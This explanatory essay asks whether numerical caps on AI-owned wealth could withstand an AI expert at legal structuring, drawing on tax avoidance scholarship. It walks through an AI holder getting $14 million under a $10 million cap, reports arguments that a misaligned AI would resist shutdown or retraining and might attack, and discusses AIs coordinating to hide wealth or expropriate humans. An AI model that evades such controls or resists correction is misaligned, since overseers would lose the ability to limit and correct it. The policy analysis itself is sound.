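# Can bright-line caps on AI wealth survive an AI with superhuman skill at legal structuring?

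## Caps on AI wealth and the difference between rules and standards

A bright-line cap on AI wealth is a legal limit on what an AI system may own or do, set as a number with fixed definitions. Such caps are still theoretical, since no legal system is known to let an AI system own anything in its own right. But some legal scholars and philosophers propose letting advanced AI systems hold property and make contracts in their own names, and a system with those rights (an "AI holder") could in time become very rich. A legislature that wanted to prevent this might set a numerical cap. Tax law has many numerical limits, and taxpayers have long paid advisers to arrange their affairs around them. An AI holder could do this work itself, perhaps better than any living lawyer, so it is unclear whether a numerical cap would remain effective.

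Courts and regulators, however, generally treat AI systems as tools, products or services, not as persons who can hold or transfer assets, as *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) notes. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned AI personhood by statute. Recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would bar AI systems from owning property, among other things.

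### Why anyone would give an AI property

The best-developed case comes from Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, and it concerns human safety rather than fairness to machines. They start from an AI that can plan over long periods and whose goals differ somewhat from its makers' (a "misaligned" AI). The company that owns it under present law will want to shut it down or retrain it once the mismatch shows. The AI will foresee this and has reason to resist, and humans, foreseeing the resistance, have reason to strike early. Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither attacked than if both did. In their illustrative numbers, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other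 gets nothing.

Ordinary commerce might help where a peace treaty would not, because after a breach of the treaty there might be no court left to enforce it. Suppose that humans sell an AI some computing power and the AI pays with a new vaccine. A court can enforce a bargain of that size, both sides gain from it, and they can trade again the next day, whereas a war of extermination happens once. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, the total passes 5,000 after 1,667 exchanges, which is more than the most successful attack would yield. The AI would also need property rights, since a right to payment is worth little if the AI's owner can seize the proceeds. In the interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib told Daniel Filan that a bank account held by an AI is probably illegal today. The set of rights also includes the right to sue over torts, which are civil wrongs such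 as deliberate damage.

Salib and Goldstein's model is a sketch, as they acknowledge. Mutual attack remains a possible equilibrium even after the grant of rights. Trade also gives no protection against an AI so powerful that it could win with trivial losses or had no use for anything humans sell. They are too quick to say that discounting future gains would, in general, merely raise the number of rounds required. If each side values the next exchange at a fraction *d* of the present one, the whole future of trade is worth at most 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. With the gentler numbers in their appendix (4 a round, against 10 for a lone attack), *d* only has to be above 0.6. The argument therefore depends on how much an AI stands to gain from trade in the long run, which a cap on wealth directly affects.

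*The case for AI property rights*, an essay by Guive Assadi last edited in January 2026, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Assadi argues that property owners have reason to protect each other's holdings, because anyone who helps rob one group makes robbery more normal and may be the next victim. He estimates Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, at roughly $1 trillion. The other forty-nine states could take it, and he thinks they don't mainly because trust in property would collapse everywhere. AIs that owned property would have the same reason not to take humans' property. Assadi names two differences from Salib and Goldstein. His argument does not assume, as theirs does, that AIs will want to buy human labour. They also take the degree of misalignment as given, while he expects property rights to reduce it, because a company could recover its training costs only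 from an AI that chose to hand over its wages, and so would have a commercial reason to build one that would. His argument requires many AIs of roughly comparable power. It fails if a single system becomes far more powerful than everyone else, or if AIs can coordinate so well that they expropriate humans together and still trust each other afterwards.

### What the proponents say about accumulation

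An AI that trades will accumulate wealth. Salib and Goldstein intend this, because an AI that can acquire computing power one unit at a time has less reason to seize all of it at once. They also recognize that a moderately powerful AI might keep the peace for years, save its earnings, and spend them on data and computing power to make itself more capable, or on weapons and political influence. At some point it would no longer fear humans or need them as customers, and an attack would then be far worse than the one its rights had postponed. Salib and Goldstein still expect rights to lower the risk on balance, because in their model a moderately powerful AI without rights almost certainly attacks.

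Salib and Goldstein propose duties for AIs, none of which caps their wealth. AIs might have to refrain from improving their own capabilities without human oversight, and from investing in weapons or political influence. They might also have to log what they use computing power for and share copies of their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) with regulators. Penalties would depend on how far a breach had moved the AI towards being beyond government control, rather than on the harm done so far, which will often be zero. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs any right to self-improvement, reproduction or comprehensive privacy.

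Their argument is in tension with a cap. They remark that governments could tax AIs so heavily as to make their property rights trivial, and that extortionate taxes on foreign companies or resident non-citizens would destroy the gains that made it worth granting those groups rights. A cap that confiscates everything above a line is a 100 per cent tax on the excess. How much damage that does depends on the AI. In the Filan interview, Salib imagines a system that cares above all about discovering prime numbers. Such a system could spend its whole income on computation every year and never reach a limit on holdings, but the limit would constrain an AI saving for one enormous project.

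Other writers come closer to a cap, but not very close. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. They answer the objection that A-corps will end up with much of the economy by saying that governments can tax and redistribute the wealth, and that voters could demand licences that tie an A-corp's size to its record of trustworthiness. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) list "restricting AI ownership of assets" among possible safeguards, along with progressive taxes on AI-generated revenue, but expect such measures to serve mostly as stopgaps. AI Frontiers suggests narrow bans, for instance on AI access to bank accounts or the stock market, while Assadi proposes no limit.

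None of these sources gives a figure for the cap, defines what would count towards it, or explains how an official would value it, and no legislature appears to have enacted one. The closest existing law is the outright ban in the four states, which works like a cap of zero. Even those bans may have a gap, because they do not settle whether a non-person may run a corporation. As AI Frontiers points out, AI agents might therefore be able to operate through a company that is itself a legal person.

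### Rules, standards, avoidance and evasion

A legal limit can be a rule or a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing: lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while a judge or official settles the content of a standard afterwards. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour, the example in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000), is a rule, so a driver who does 70 has broken it even on an empty road. A sign that read "drive at a reasonable speed" would set a standard, and the driver would not know exactly what it required until a court had considered the rain, the traffic and the state of his brakes.

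Kaplow insists that a law's length and detail are separate from whether it is a rule or a standard. A law with a thousand pages of definitions is still a rule if its content is fixed in advance, and a standard can be as short as the word "abusive". A legislature that answers each new trick with another paragraph of definitions is therefore only making its rule longer. The distinction is not perfectly clean, however. A judge may need to interpret words such as "own" even in a statute that consists of thresholds, and many tax systems add a standard on top of their rules (a general anti-avoidance rule, which is a standard in Kaplow's sense despite its name).

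Rules provide certainty but fit their purpose poorly. A cap on wealth would catch a harmless AI with $11 million in a savings account and miss a dangerous one that spends every dollar of a large income on lobbying. Lawyers call the first fault overinclusiveness and the second, which planners exploit, underinclusiveness.

Avoidance means satisfying the words of a law while defeating its purpose, whereas evasion means breaking the law by concealment or false statement. Suppose a town limits parking in any one bay to two hours so that shoppers can find a space. Two shop assistants who swap bays every two hours are practising avoidance, because they obey the rule but keep two spaces from customers all day. A third assistant, who leaves his car where it is and puts a false arrival time on the dashboard, commits evasion. A more observant warden would catch the third assistant but could not ticket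 the other two, because they have broken no rule.

### A hypothetical cap of $10 million

Since no real cap exists to examine, an invented one has to serve:

> An AI holder may not own net assets worth more than $10 million, measured on 31 December each year.

The figure is arbitrary. This hypothetical law is meant to limit AI economic power. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* raises the concern behind it, that AI systems could collectively hold enough wealth to sway markets, affect political outcomes or withhold resources from human use. But the law's text limits a quantity that the legislature hopes will track power, rather than power itself. Whether it does track power depends on four terms: "own", "assets", "net" and the date.

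The word "own" is the most fragile. An A-corp's shares belong to humans by design, so the AI that runs it owns none of the company but may direct all its assets. Arbel and colleagues suggest that human owners might pay their AIs "salaries" by letting them use some company assets for the AIs' own goals. This would give an AI the use of wealth without title to it. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* raises the same concern about AIs that manage money for others, since the line between managing property and holding it can quickly disappear in practice.

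A cap on assets needs a list of what counts as an asset and a method of valuing it. *Against Coercion* (2026), which also argues for AI property, would give an AI inalienable ownership of its own weights and of the computing resources it needs to exist. If those count, a capable system may be over the limit on the day the law first recognises it. If they do not, an AI can reduce its measured wealth by spending cash on improving itself. Of the ways an AI could use savings to gain power, self-improvement is the one Salib and Goldstein fear most.

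The cap applies to net assets, which are assets minus debts, so an AI holder can control a great deal of industry and stay under it. If it has $500 million of factories and $495 million of loans, its net assets are $5 million, half the permitted amount. A test on 31 December also doesn't measure what the AI holds during the rest of the year.

A cap per holder also works only if someone can count the holders, which is difficult because AIs can copy, split and merge. A thousand copies with $10 million each would together have $10 billion. Arbel and colleagues devote their article to this problem, and it is one reason Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs a right to reproduce. The discussion of the four terms assumes that officials can count AI holders and know which one they are dealing with.

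### Superhuman skill at legal structuring

Legal structuring means choosing and drafting legal arrangements, such as companies, contracts, trusts and loans, to produce a desired legal result. A planner is superhuman at this if it can search more combinations of legal provisions than the best human advisers, draft the documents faster, and better predict what officials and courts will do with them. This definition doesn't imply that such a planner exists yet.

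Search matters because schemes usually combine provisions that are harmless on their own. If 200 provisions of company, property, trust and insolvency law touch the cap, they form 1,313,400 sets of three. Nearly all of these are worthless, but no firm of advisers could check them all to find the few that work. Speed matters when the law changes, because a planner that can redraft a whole structure overnight loses very little when the legislature closes a gap. Prediction is perhaps the most valuable of the three abilities, since a scheme that works on paper can still fail in court, and a planner that knows which schemes will fail can avoid them.

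Hiding assets is a different skill from legal structuring. An AI holder that keeps $4 million in an undeclared account and reports $9 million has broken the cap and lied about it. The duties that Salib and Goldstein propose seem well chosen for such cases, because logs, disclosure and the denial of privacy all make concealment harder. They do much less against legal avoidance. An AI holder could open its books completely, file an accurate return every year, and still control a hundred times the cap through companies it does not own. Penalties would not apply either, because the holder has not breached the cap. Salib and Goldstein observe that harsh penalties are less of a burden on unusually competent actors, who can comply more easily. But those same actors may find it as easy to defeat a bright-line cap's purpose as to comply with its wording.

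## The view that a capable planner defeats any bright-line cap

The main argument that planners will get round any precise limit comes from tax scholarship. In *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), a law review article on why tax rules grow so complicated, David Weisbach argues that even a careful drafter ends up with a long code full of gaps, because taxpayers decide what to do after they have read it.

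### How a rare transaction becomes a common one

Drafters write rules with the usual cases in mind because working out the right treatment of every unusual case takes time, and Kaplow's analysis of rules and standards suggests that this effort is wasted on cases that almost never arise. The resulting rules give sensible results for ordinary transactions and arbitrary results for some unusual ones. In many areas of law, such as parking, this does little harm because people don't seek out the unusual cases to take advantage of the rule.

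Tax is different because the way the law taxes a transaction affects how many people carry it out. Once advisers notice that the law taxes some rare transaction too lightly, they sell it to clients who would never otherwise have thought of it, and it becomes common. Weisbach imagines 1,000 possible rare transactions, of which only 10 would occur if none carried a tax advantage. Suppose, to add an invented figure to his, that a rule gives the wrong answer for 50 of the 1,000, distributed at random. There is only about a 40 per cent chance that any of those 50 is among the 10 already occurring, so a survey of current business practice would probably find nothing wrong with the rule, even though planners could exploit all 50 mistakes.

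Weisbach's example is the "mixing bowl" partnership. US law generally doesn't tax people when they put property into a partnership, or when the partnership distributes property to them. These rules suit people who pool their property to start a business and later wind it up. Suppose Ann owns land worth $10 million that cost her $1 million, and Ben owns shares with the same value and cost. If they swap directly, each has a taxable gain of $9 million. If they instead put the land and shares into a partnership, which later gives the land to Ben and the shares to Ann, the result is the same swap, but under these two rules neither owes tax yet. Few people would form such a partnership for business reasons, but many would do so to postpone the tax.

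Congress narrowed the gap in three steps. In 1989 it taxed partners whose contributed property went to another partner within five years. In 1992 it added a matching rule for partners who contributed property and then received different property from the partnership, and in 1997 it lengthened both periods to seven years. Each step needed its own definitions and exceptions, and ordinary partnerships now have to track who contributed what and when. Ann and Ben can still avoid these rules by waiting seven years, though another rule might still apply.

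### Why a longer code favours a faster planner

Each repair adds a rule that can combine with every rule already in the code. The swap needs both of the original partnership rules, and neither was a mistake by itself. The eleventh rule in a code adds 10 pairs and 45 sets of three, while the 101st adds 100 pairs and 4,950 sets of three. A drafter who wants to be sure that a new rule opens no gap therefore has far more to check when the code is long, even if the rule itself is short.

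Many rules have no bearing on each other, and a new rule may close some combinations as it opens others. But fast search is still more valuable in a long code than in a short one. Imagine a firm of advisers that can check 50 combinations a day. Ten rules give 165 pairs and triples, which the firm can check in under four days. A machine a thousand times faster needs only minutes, but that saves the client less than a week. A hundred rules give 166,650 pairs and triples. The firm would need more than thirteen years of working days to check them, by which time the law would have changed, while the machine would need less than four days. A legislature that answers every scheme with more detail therefore increases the machine's advantage over both human advisers and human officials.

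Rules in different countries also interact. In *Hacking the Tax Code*, Bruce Schneier (2020), who writes mainly on computer security, gives the example of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which companies such as Google and Apple used to reduce their US tax. The scheme relied partly on a mismatch between Irish law, which located a company where it was managed, and US law, which located it where it was registered. A company registered in Ireland and run from Bermuda could therefore be resident in neither country for tax. If two countries have 100 rules each, 10,000 of the 19,900 possible pairs join a rule from one country to a rule from the other, and neither legislature controls both rules in such a pair.

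### Cliffs and creative compliance

Bright lines also create cliffs, where a small change in the facts brings a large change in the legal result. A flat income tax of 20 per cent has no cliff, because someone who earns another dollar pays another twenty cents. The penalty determines whether the $10 million cap has a cliff at the limit itself. An AI holder with $10,000,001 loses one dollar if the state takes only the excess, but loses its right to trade if that is the penalty for any breach.

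Whatever the penalty, the definitions are all-or-nothing. A machine worth $3 million counts in full if the AI "owns" it and otherwise not at all. New paperwork can therefore remove the whole $3 million from the calculation while leaving the AI with almost the same use of the machine.

*When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet 2001) describes how British companies exploited a cliff of this sort in the 1980s. Company law required a parent company to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in the group's accounts. Company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity capital or controlled the composition of B's board. So A took the ordinary shares, which made up exactly half of the capital, and A's bank took the other half as preference shares. Each appointed half the directors, but A's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one. A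 could therefore win every board vote, just as it could have with 51 per cent of the capital, but B was not legally its subsidiary. Well-known companies routinely used these "orphan subsidiaries" to keep borrowing out of their group accounts.

McBarnet calls avoidance in any area of law "creative compliance", and she mainly studies why enforcement copes with it so badly. A creative complier claims to have obeyed the law and has a barrister's opinion to support the claim, so officials must defeat it before they can punish anyone. Often nobody contests it. Even when a scheme fails in court, its user seldom faces the penalties or the stigma of fraud. A planner that can produce schemes easily therefore risks little by trying many.

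A precise list is particularly easy to work around. British financial firms avoided national insurance, a payroll contribution, by paying large bonuses in shares, which were exempt. The government extended the charge to payment in any "traded commodity on a recognised exchange". The firms then switched to fine wine, which employees could immediately sell for cash but which was not traded on a recognised exchange.

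### Getting $14 million under a $10 million cap

Similar methods would work on the invented cap, under which an AI holder may not own net assets worth more than $10 million on 31 December. Suppose that in early December an AI holder has $7 million in cash and bonds, $3 million of computers and $4 million of shares in a private company. It has no debts, so it is $4 million over the limit. Suppose also that the statute defines "assets" as property to which the holder has legal title, and that an independent appraiser values them.

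The AI can begin with the timing of its debts. It asks its supplier to bill it on 31 December for the whole of the next year's electricity and computing time, at a cost of $2 million, payable in January. That night it owes $2 million and has received only a right to future services, which isn't counted because it is not property with a legal title. This exploits the words "net" and "31 December", and brings the measured total down to $12 million. An ordinary loan would not help, because the borrowed cash would be counted and would cancel out the debt.

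Next it changes the legal character of a claim. It transfers its computers to a company that a human associate owns, and instead of cash it takes a contract for their exclusive use until they wear out. The computers stay in the same racks and run the same programs, but the AI no longer "owns" them, and the total falls to $9 million. McBarnet found that some British student residences did much the same with their boilers when the government proposed to charge value added tax on domestic fuel. The residences left the boilers in the basement but sold them to a separate company, which bought the fuel, reclaimed the tax and sold the residences hot water, which was not taxed.

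Last, the AI exploits the word "worth". It signs an agreement not to sell its shares for five years, though it never meant to sell them. Buyers pay less for shares they can't resell, so the appraiser values its $4 million of shares at 35 per cent less, or $2.6 million. (Families planning for US estate tax have long obtained discounts in broadly this way.) Without lying or hiding anything, the AI has reduced its measured net assets to $7.6 million, which leaves it room to earn another $2.4 million.

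A drafter could answer each move with a new definition, but the planner could respond to that as well, and each definition would catch some holders who were not planning anything:

| Word in the cap | New definition | The planner's next move | Who else it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| "net" and "31 December" | A debt counts only after the holder has received what it pays for | Take delivery in December of services that leave no asset behind, such as further training of the AI itself | A holder that owes a deposit on a genuine order |
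| "own" | Ownership includes any right to use property for more than a year | Sign eleven-month contracts that both sides expect to renew | A holder that rents an office for two years |
| "worth" | Appraisers ignore any restriction that the holder agreed to | Have the company impose the restriction on all its shareholders | A holder whose outside investors insisted on the restriction |

Only one of the three repairs, made alone, puts the AI over the limit. If the legislature deals only with the timing of debts, the AI's total is $9.6 million, and if it deals only with valuation, the total is $9 million. Closing the gap in "own" brings the total to $10.6 million, but that gap is the hardest to close. Counting whatever the AI controls, instead of listing forms of ownership, may not close it. Parliament tried something similar in 1989, when it replaced the precise test for subsidiaries with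 a broad one that covered, among other things, whether the parent "actually exercised control". Companies responded with what McBarnet calls the "deadlocked joint venture", in which two firms each held half and claimed that neither was in control, so the venture stayed out of both sets of accounts.

### Loopholes as software bugs

The argument so far applies to any patient planner with good lawyers. Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, explains why an AI might be a much better planner. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it said was too good at finding software security flaws for general release. Schneier suspects the announcement was partly salesmanship, since other models had comparable abilities, but he takes the abilities seriously. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, and has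 fixed them. He argues that tax law is also "a series of algorithms with inputs and outputs". Its loopholes correspond to vulnerabilities and avoidance strategies to exploits, so a system that is good at finding software vulnerabilities should also be good at finding tax loopholes.

He does not know how many loopholes exist and suggests there might be ten or a thousand. He is confident that the big investment banks are already looking for them in secret, but offers no evidence. His stronger point is that loopholes are slow to close. A software company can fix a flaw in days, whereas a country usually takes years to amend its tax code, with lobbyists pressing legislators to leave the gap open. An AI with wealth close to the cap could presumably hire lobbyists too. He cites the US treatment of carried interest, which lets fund managers pay tax on much of their income at the lower rates for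 capital gains and has survived several administrations' attempts to end it.

The comparison with software is weakest in testing. A program that finds a flaw in a browser can test an attack immediately, but a tax scheme may not be tested until a court case several years later. Schneier accepts that AIs will come up with many tricks that fail, and expects lawyers and accountants to pick out the good ones. Five years earlier, in *The Coming AI Hackers*, he had gone further, writing that an AI can search for such tricks only if it has formalised rules, a defined goal and some feedback on its performance. He expected ambiguity in the law to prevent such a search for a while and keep tax lawyers employed.

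The fixed definitions in a bright-line cap are meant to remove ambiguity, but they also make it easier for an AI holder to test ways around the cap. It could recalculate its net assets under thousands of possible arrangements and get a number each time, which is close to the instant feedback a software attacker gets. It would still not know whether a judge would accept its reading of "own", but the more of these questions the drafter settles in advance, the fewer are left for a judge to decide.

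The obstacle may be shrinking for less tidy laws as well. Lawsky (2024), in *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations*, considers it realistic to translate much of tax law into formal logic with the help of language models and purpose-built programming languages. Computers could then test a statute for consistency. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy*, work directly from the text of the law, without hand-coding it. Governments could use such tools on a bill before passing it. Schneier thinks this will eventually favour the defence, after a dangerous transition in which planners search all the untested laws.

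### From some leakage to unlimited leakage

Weisbach's mechanism and McBarnet's cases are good evidence that some wealth would escape a bright-line cap. The stronger view discussed here, that this escape is inevitable and has no limit, also depends on assuming that the AI holder wants to avoid the cap and that avoiding it costs very little.

A planner can be skilled enough to get around a cap without wanting to. McBarnet argues that creative compliance requires both a flexible law and a planner who treats the law as material to work on rather than a policy to respect. A superb planner that accepted the cap's purpose would not exploit its gaps. Concern for reputation, fear of punishment and lack of time all restrain people, but Schneier expects AIs to be free of such limits. That seems too sweeping for an AI holder, which would need a reputation to trade and would have property to lose. Still,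 the cap exists because some AI holders would surely want more than $10 million.

The cost of planning is a more serious difficulty. When a government passes a narrow reform aimed at one tax scheme, taxpayers sometimes abandon the scheme and sometimes change the deal just enough to escape the new rule. Schizer (2001), in *Frictions as a Constraint on Tax Planning*, finds that the outcome often depends on "frictions", meaning constraints from outside the tax law, such as transaction costs and the way a deal will look in a company's accounts. He illustrates this with two US provisions with the same statutory language. One treats certain hedges as if the taxpayer had sold the asset, and the other treats certain contracts as if the taxpayer owned it. If one provision stops avoidance and the other doesn't, their shared wording can't explain the difference. A cap would need a rule like the second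 provision to cover an AI that has swapped its computers for a contract.

Gentry and Schizer (2003), in *Frictions and Tax-Motivated Hedging*, looked for frictions in actual deals. They studied exchangeable securities, which a company sells to the public and repays based on the price of shares it holds in another firm. The company gets cash and sheds much of the risk in those shares without selling them, which postpones the tax on its gain. The study found 61 such transactions between 1993 and 2001, with proceeds of $24 billion. The non-tax costs were high enough to discourage taxpayers from hedging this way, but many preferred to hedge through private contracts with derivatives dealers. Frictions can therefore protect a cap only if they make every way around it expensive.

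A cap also gives its subjects an unusually strong reason to pay the costs of avoidance. Someone who faces a 20 per cent tax on $4 million will spend at most $800,000 to avoid it. If the state confiscates everything above the cap, an AI that holds $4 million over it would rationally spend almost all of that excess to keep the rest. Costs that make an ordinary tax scheme pointless might hardly deter the AI.

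Still, some simple rules have survived tax planning, and Weisbach himself names depreciation as one. Tax law lets a business write off the cost of a machine over a fixed number of years, set by the type of machine rather than by how fast each one wears out. The schedule must be wrong for nearly every machine, but planners haven't defeated it, probably because a business cannot turn a lorry into a computer by redrafting a contract. To get more of a generous write-off, it has to buy more of the favoured machines and bear the consequences of owning them. Investors did trade depreciation deductions through leasing deals, but those deals exploited the rules on who counts as a machine's owner, not the schedule itself.

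The three moves against the cap differ in the same way, as an AI holder with $1 billion instead of $14 million shows. A 35 per cent discount on all its assets would still leave $650 million. To get under the limit by timing debts alone, it would need $990 million of bills for future services every December, and a supplier willing to send them. It could escape the cap entirely only by holding its wealth in ways that the definition of "own" doesn't cover. Unlimited avoidance, if it happens, will therefore come mostly through that definition.

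This is also where the AI depends most on someone else. Creditors could take its computers if the associate who holds title to them goes bankrupt, or the associate could decide to keep them. If the chance of losing the property in such ways is 2 per cent a year, a thirty-year arrangement has only a 55 per cent chance of surviving. Suing would not restore the AI's position. A court might award it $3 million for the lost computers, but that money would count as its own and raise its measured net assets from $7.6 million to $10.6 million.

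Superhuman skill would let the AI find schemes and draft documents with almost no effort, and would help it choose honest associates and write better contracts with them. Human associates might still cheat, and the temptation would grow with the sum they held. The AI might do better with another AI that shared its goals, if that AI had room under its own cap or controlled a company that humans owned. How much wealth the AI could keep outside its cap would then depend mainly on how many such partners it could find.

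## The view that well-built rules can hold

Defenders of rules can accept Weisbach's account of the mixing bowl and reply that Congress was measuring the wrong thing. A law that pays a pension from age 67 also draws a bright line, but no adviser can help a client reach 67 early. Some people lie about their age, which is evasion rather than legal avoidance, and birth certificates prevent most of it. On this view, a rule holds if it depends on facts that are hard to change, so a legislature that chose its facts well could cap AI wealth with a numerical limit.

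### Why a law that applies often should be a rule

The economic case for rules comes from Kaplow. Rules usually cost more to create, because someone must work out the answers beforehand. Standards cost more to use, because people must predict what a court will decide, and the court must then decide it. So the choice depends largely on how often the law will apply. Suppose a rule costs $5 million to write and $1,000 each time someone applies it, while a standard costs $200,000 to write and $25,000 each time. The rule is cheaper beyond 200 cases. A cap would apply to every AI holder every year. With 100,000 holders, the rule would cost $105 million in its first year and the standard about $2.5 billion.

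Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires. Rules also remove one way for the largest holders to influence the limit. If the law forbids "excessive" wealth, a judge will probably look at what AI holders usually own, and the largest can shift that norm by growing. They can lobby over a numerical cap before the legislature sets it, but their later behaviour doesn't change it.

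Weisbach's point that planners make rare cases common defeats Kaplow's frequency argument when an unusual case is cheap to produce, as when a new contract changes who "owns" a computer. The point is much weaker when the unusual case costs more to produce than it saves. Once a scheme spreads to 10,000 holders, Kaplow's argument also supports a rule against that scheme, though planners keep whatever they gain before the rule takes effect.

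### Features that make a rule hard to plan around

Whether a cap holds depends largely on its base, the quantity that the law measures. Income is a poor base. The US tax code defines gross income as "income from whatever source derived", which leaves the courts to say what income is. Temple Law School's *Tax is Not All Rules* argues that the word works as a standard, which would explain why the tax authority hasn't pursued fans who catch record-breaking baseballs. Gross receipts, meaning everything that comes in with no deduction for costs, leave less to argue about, because a customer's payment counts whether it is a fee, a rent or a price. Loans have to count too, or customers would "lend" the AI the price of their purchases and never ask for the money back. The measure is crude, since a wholesaler that keeps 2 per cent of its receipts looks as rich as a patent owner with the same receipts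 that keeps nearly everything.

Computing power is harder still to relabel, because a data centre can meter the operations an AI runs. The count is the same whether the AI owns, rents or borrows the chips. It also tracks the AI's self-improvement more closely than wealth does. But better software gets more done with the same number of operations, and lobbying needs very few.

Rules hold better when someone other than the planner does the measuring. When an employer withholds tax from wages, the worker has little chance to describe them as something else, and misreporting is far rarer for wages than for income that nobody else reports. Under a cap, banks could report an AI's balance and refuse deposits that would take it over the limit. The AI would have to persuade a bank to risk its licence to relabel a deposit. McBarnet found that officials often never contest a scheme. With withholding,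 their inaction favours the state, because it already has the money and the planner has to ask for it back and explain why. Still, a bank can report only what passes through it, and it classifies payments by the law's definitions.

Averaging net assets over the year deals with tricks of timing. If an AI receives a $2 million bill on 31 December and pays it 20 days later, its net assets on that date fall by $2 million, but its average over the year falls by only about $110,000. To lower the average by $2 million this way, it would need a $36.5 million bill. But a daily average needs daily values. Banks have them for cash and exchanges have them for listed shares, but nobody has them for a private company.

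Attribution rules count related holdings together. US tax law often treats people as owning shares that belong to their spouses, children or companies, and a cap could likewise treat a thousand copies of one AI as a single holder. Such rules work best without thresholds. The British "orphan subsidiary" depended on the threshold at half the capital. If the law had made each investor report its own share of the subsidiary's debts, a parent that cut its stake from 51 to 50 per cent would have reported almost as much debt as before. The deadlocked joint venture would not have kept the debts off the firms' accounts either, because each firm would have reported half of them regardless of who was in control.

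A closed list of permitted assets forbids everything not on it. Britain's national insurance charge on bonuses worked the other way, covering only listed forms of payment, so bonuses paid in fine wine escaped it. Had Parliament charged every bonus except those on a short list of exemptions, the wine would have been chargeable from the start. A superhuman planner would mainly produce new arrangements, and under a closed list these are of no use until an official approves them. Planners can still put a forbidden asset inside a permitted one. EU investment funds for ordinary savers may hold only certain kinds of asset, which do not include gold, but some funds have bought exchange-traded securities whose price follows gold.

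### The global minimum tax

A rule can also set a minimum charge based on a company's published accounts. Companies like to report high profits to investors and low profits to tax authorities, so a charge on the profit they report to investors makes those two aims conflict. The largest experiment of this kind is the global minimum tax, or Pillar Two, which came out of a plan that more than 135 jurisdictions joined in October 2021. According to the OECD's *Global Anti-Base Erosion Model Rules (Pillar Two)*, the guide of the intergovernmental body that coordinates it, the tax tops up what a group pays in any jurisdiction where its effective rate is below the minimum. That minimum is 15 per cent, and the tax covers multinational groups with a turnover of at least €750 million, as the news site RegFollower explains. For each country, in simplified form:

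> effective rate = tax paid ÷ profit
>
> top-up tax = (15% − effective rate) × (profit − exclusion)

Profit is calculated from the group's consolidated accounts, with adjustments. The exclusion for some profit from real local activity will eventually equal 5 per cent of local wages plus 5 per cent of the value of local buildings and equipment. Higher percentages apply until 2033.

Suppose a group makes a profit of €100 million in a country where it pays €5 million of tax, has a wage bill of €20 million and owns €40 million of buildings and equipment. Its effective rate is 5 per cent and its exclusion is €3 million, so the top-up is 10 per cent of €97 million, or €9.7 million, which brings its total tax to €14.7 million. Suppose a scheme then cuts the ordinary tax to €3 million without changing the profit in the accounts. The top-up rises to 12 per cent of €97 million, or €11.64 million, so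 the total falls by only €60,000, to €14.64 million.

To save much more, the group would have to report less profit, which its investors might dislike. An AI holder with no investors or lenders would have no such reason to report high profits, so a cap based on its accounts would depend on the auditor. Accounts can also mislead, as they did with the orphan subsidiaries.

Pillar Two also gives several countries a chance to collect the tax. The country where the profit arises can charge a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can collect under the "income inclusion rule". If that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can collect under the "undertaxed profits rule". A tax haven that refuses to charge the top-up therefore leaves the money for another government to collect.

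The United States objected to the undertaxed profits rule because it could make a foreign subsidiary pay tax on a US group's American profits. According to Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax*, the Trump administration withdrew from the global minimum tax project in January 2025, and in May Congress proposed extra taxes on recipients in countries with "unfair foreign taxes". In June the G7 agreed to exclude US-headed groups, and Congress dropped its proposal. The OECD published the resulting "side-by-side" package on 5 January 2026. Once other countries adopt the change, US groups can elect a top-up of zero under both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, but they still owe any domestic top-up taxes. At the start of 2026 no other country's groups qualified. The OECD has promised to review the system by 2029, and Skadden (2026) notes that the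 review may lead to changes.

In the example above, having a US parent would reduce the €9.7 million top-up to zero if the low-tax country had no domestic top-up tax. Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System And New Safe Harbors* raises the possibility that this advantage will lead some foreign groups to move their parent company to the United States, but does not claim that any have.

The early news from tax havens is better for the defenders of rules. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) collects reports that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large revenues from the Pillar 2 tax. Guernsey's Treasury lead told the *Financial Times* that fewer than 10 per cent of multinationals were leaving because of it. He has an interest in saying so, and companies may still be waiting to see how the rules settle. Revenue collected in havens is also a poor measure of success. Andrew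 Leahey, a tax scholar whom Speck quotes, would judge the tax by whether multinationals pay more tax overall and have less reason to shift their profits.

Pillar Two's largest gap came from a powerful government threatening retaliation, not from a tax planner finding a loophole. A wealth cap would have the same weakness if one country let AIs hold wealth without a cap. Other countries could follow Pillar Two's approach and apply their own cap to any AI that traded with their residents, but they would have to withstand the same kind of pressure.

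### The $10 million cap, redrafted

With the features above, the invented cap might read:

One possible set of rules would cap an AI holder's assets at an average of $10 million over any 365 days, without subtracting debts. The holder could have only bank deposits, government bonds, shares traded on a recognised exchange, and computers. Its assets would include anything that it, or any copy of it, has a legal right to use, sell or profit from. Its programs could not run more than a fixed number of operations a year. Banks, brokers and data centres would have to report its holdings and computing use every day and refuse any transaction that would breach these limits. If its audited accounts showed more assets than these reports did, the accounts would prevail.

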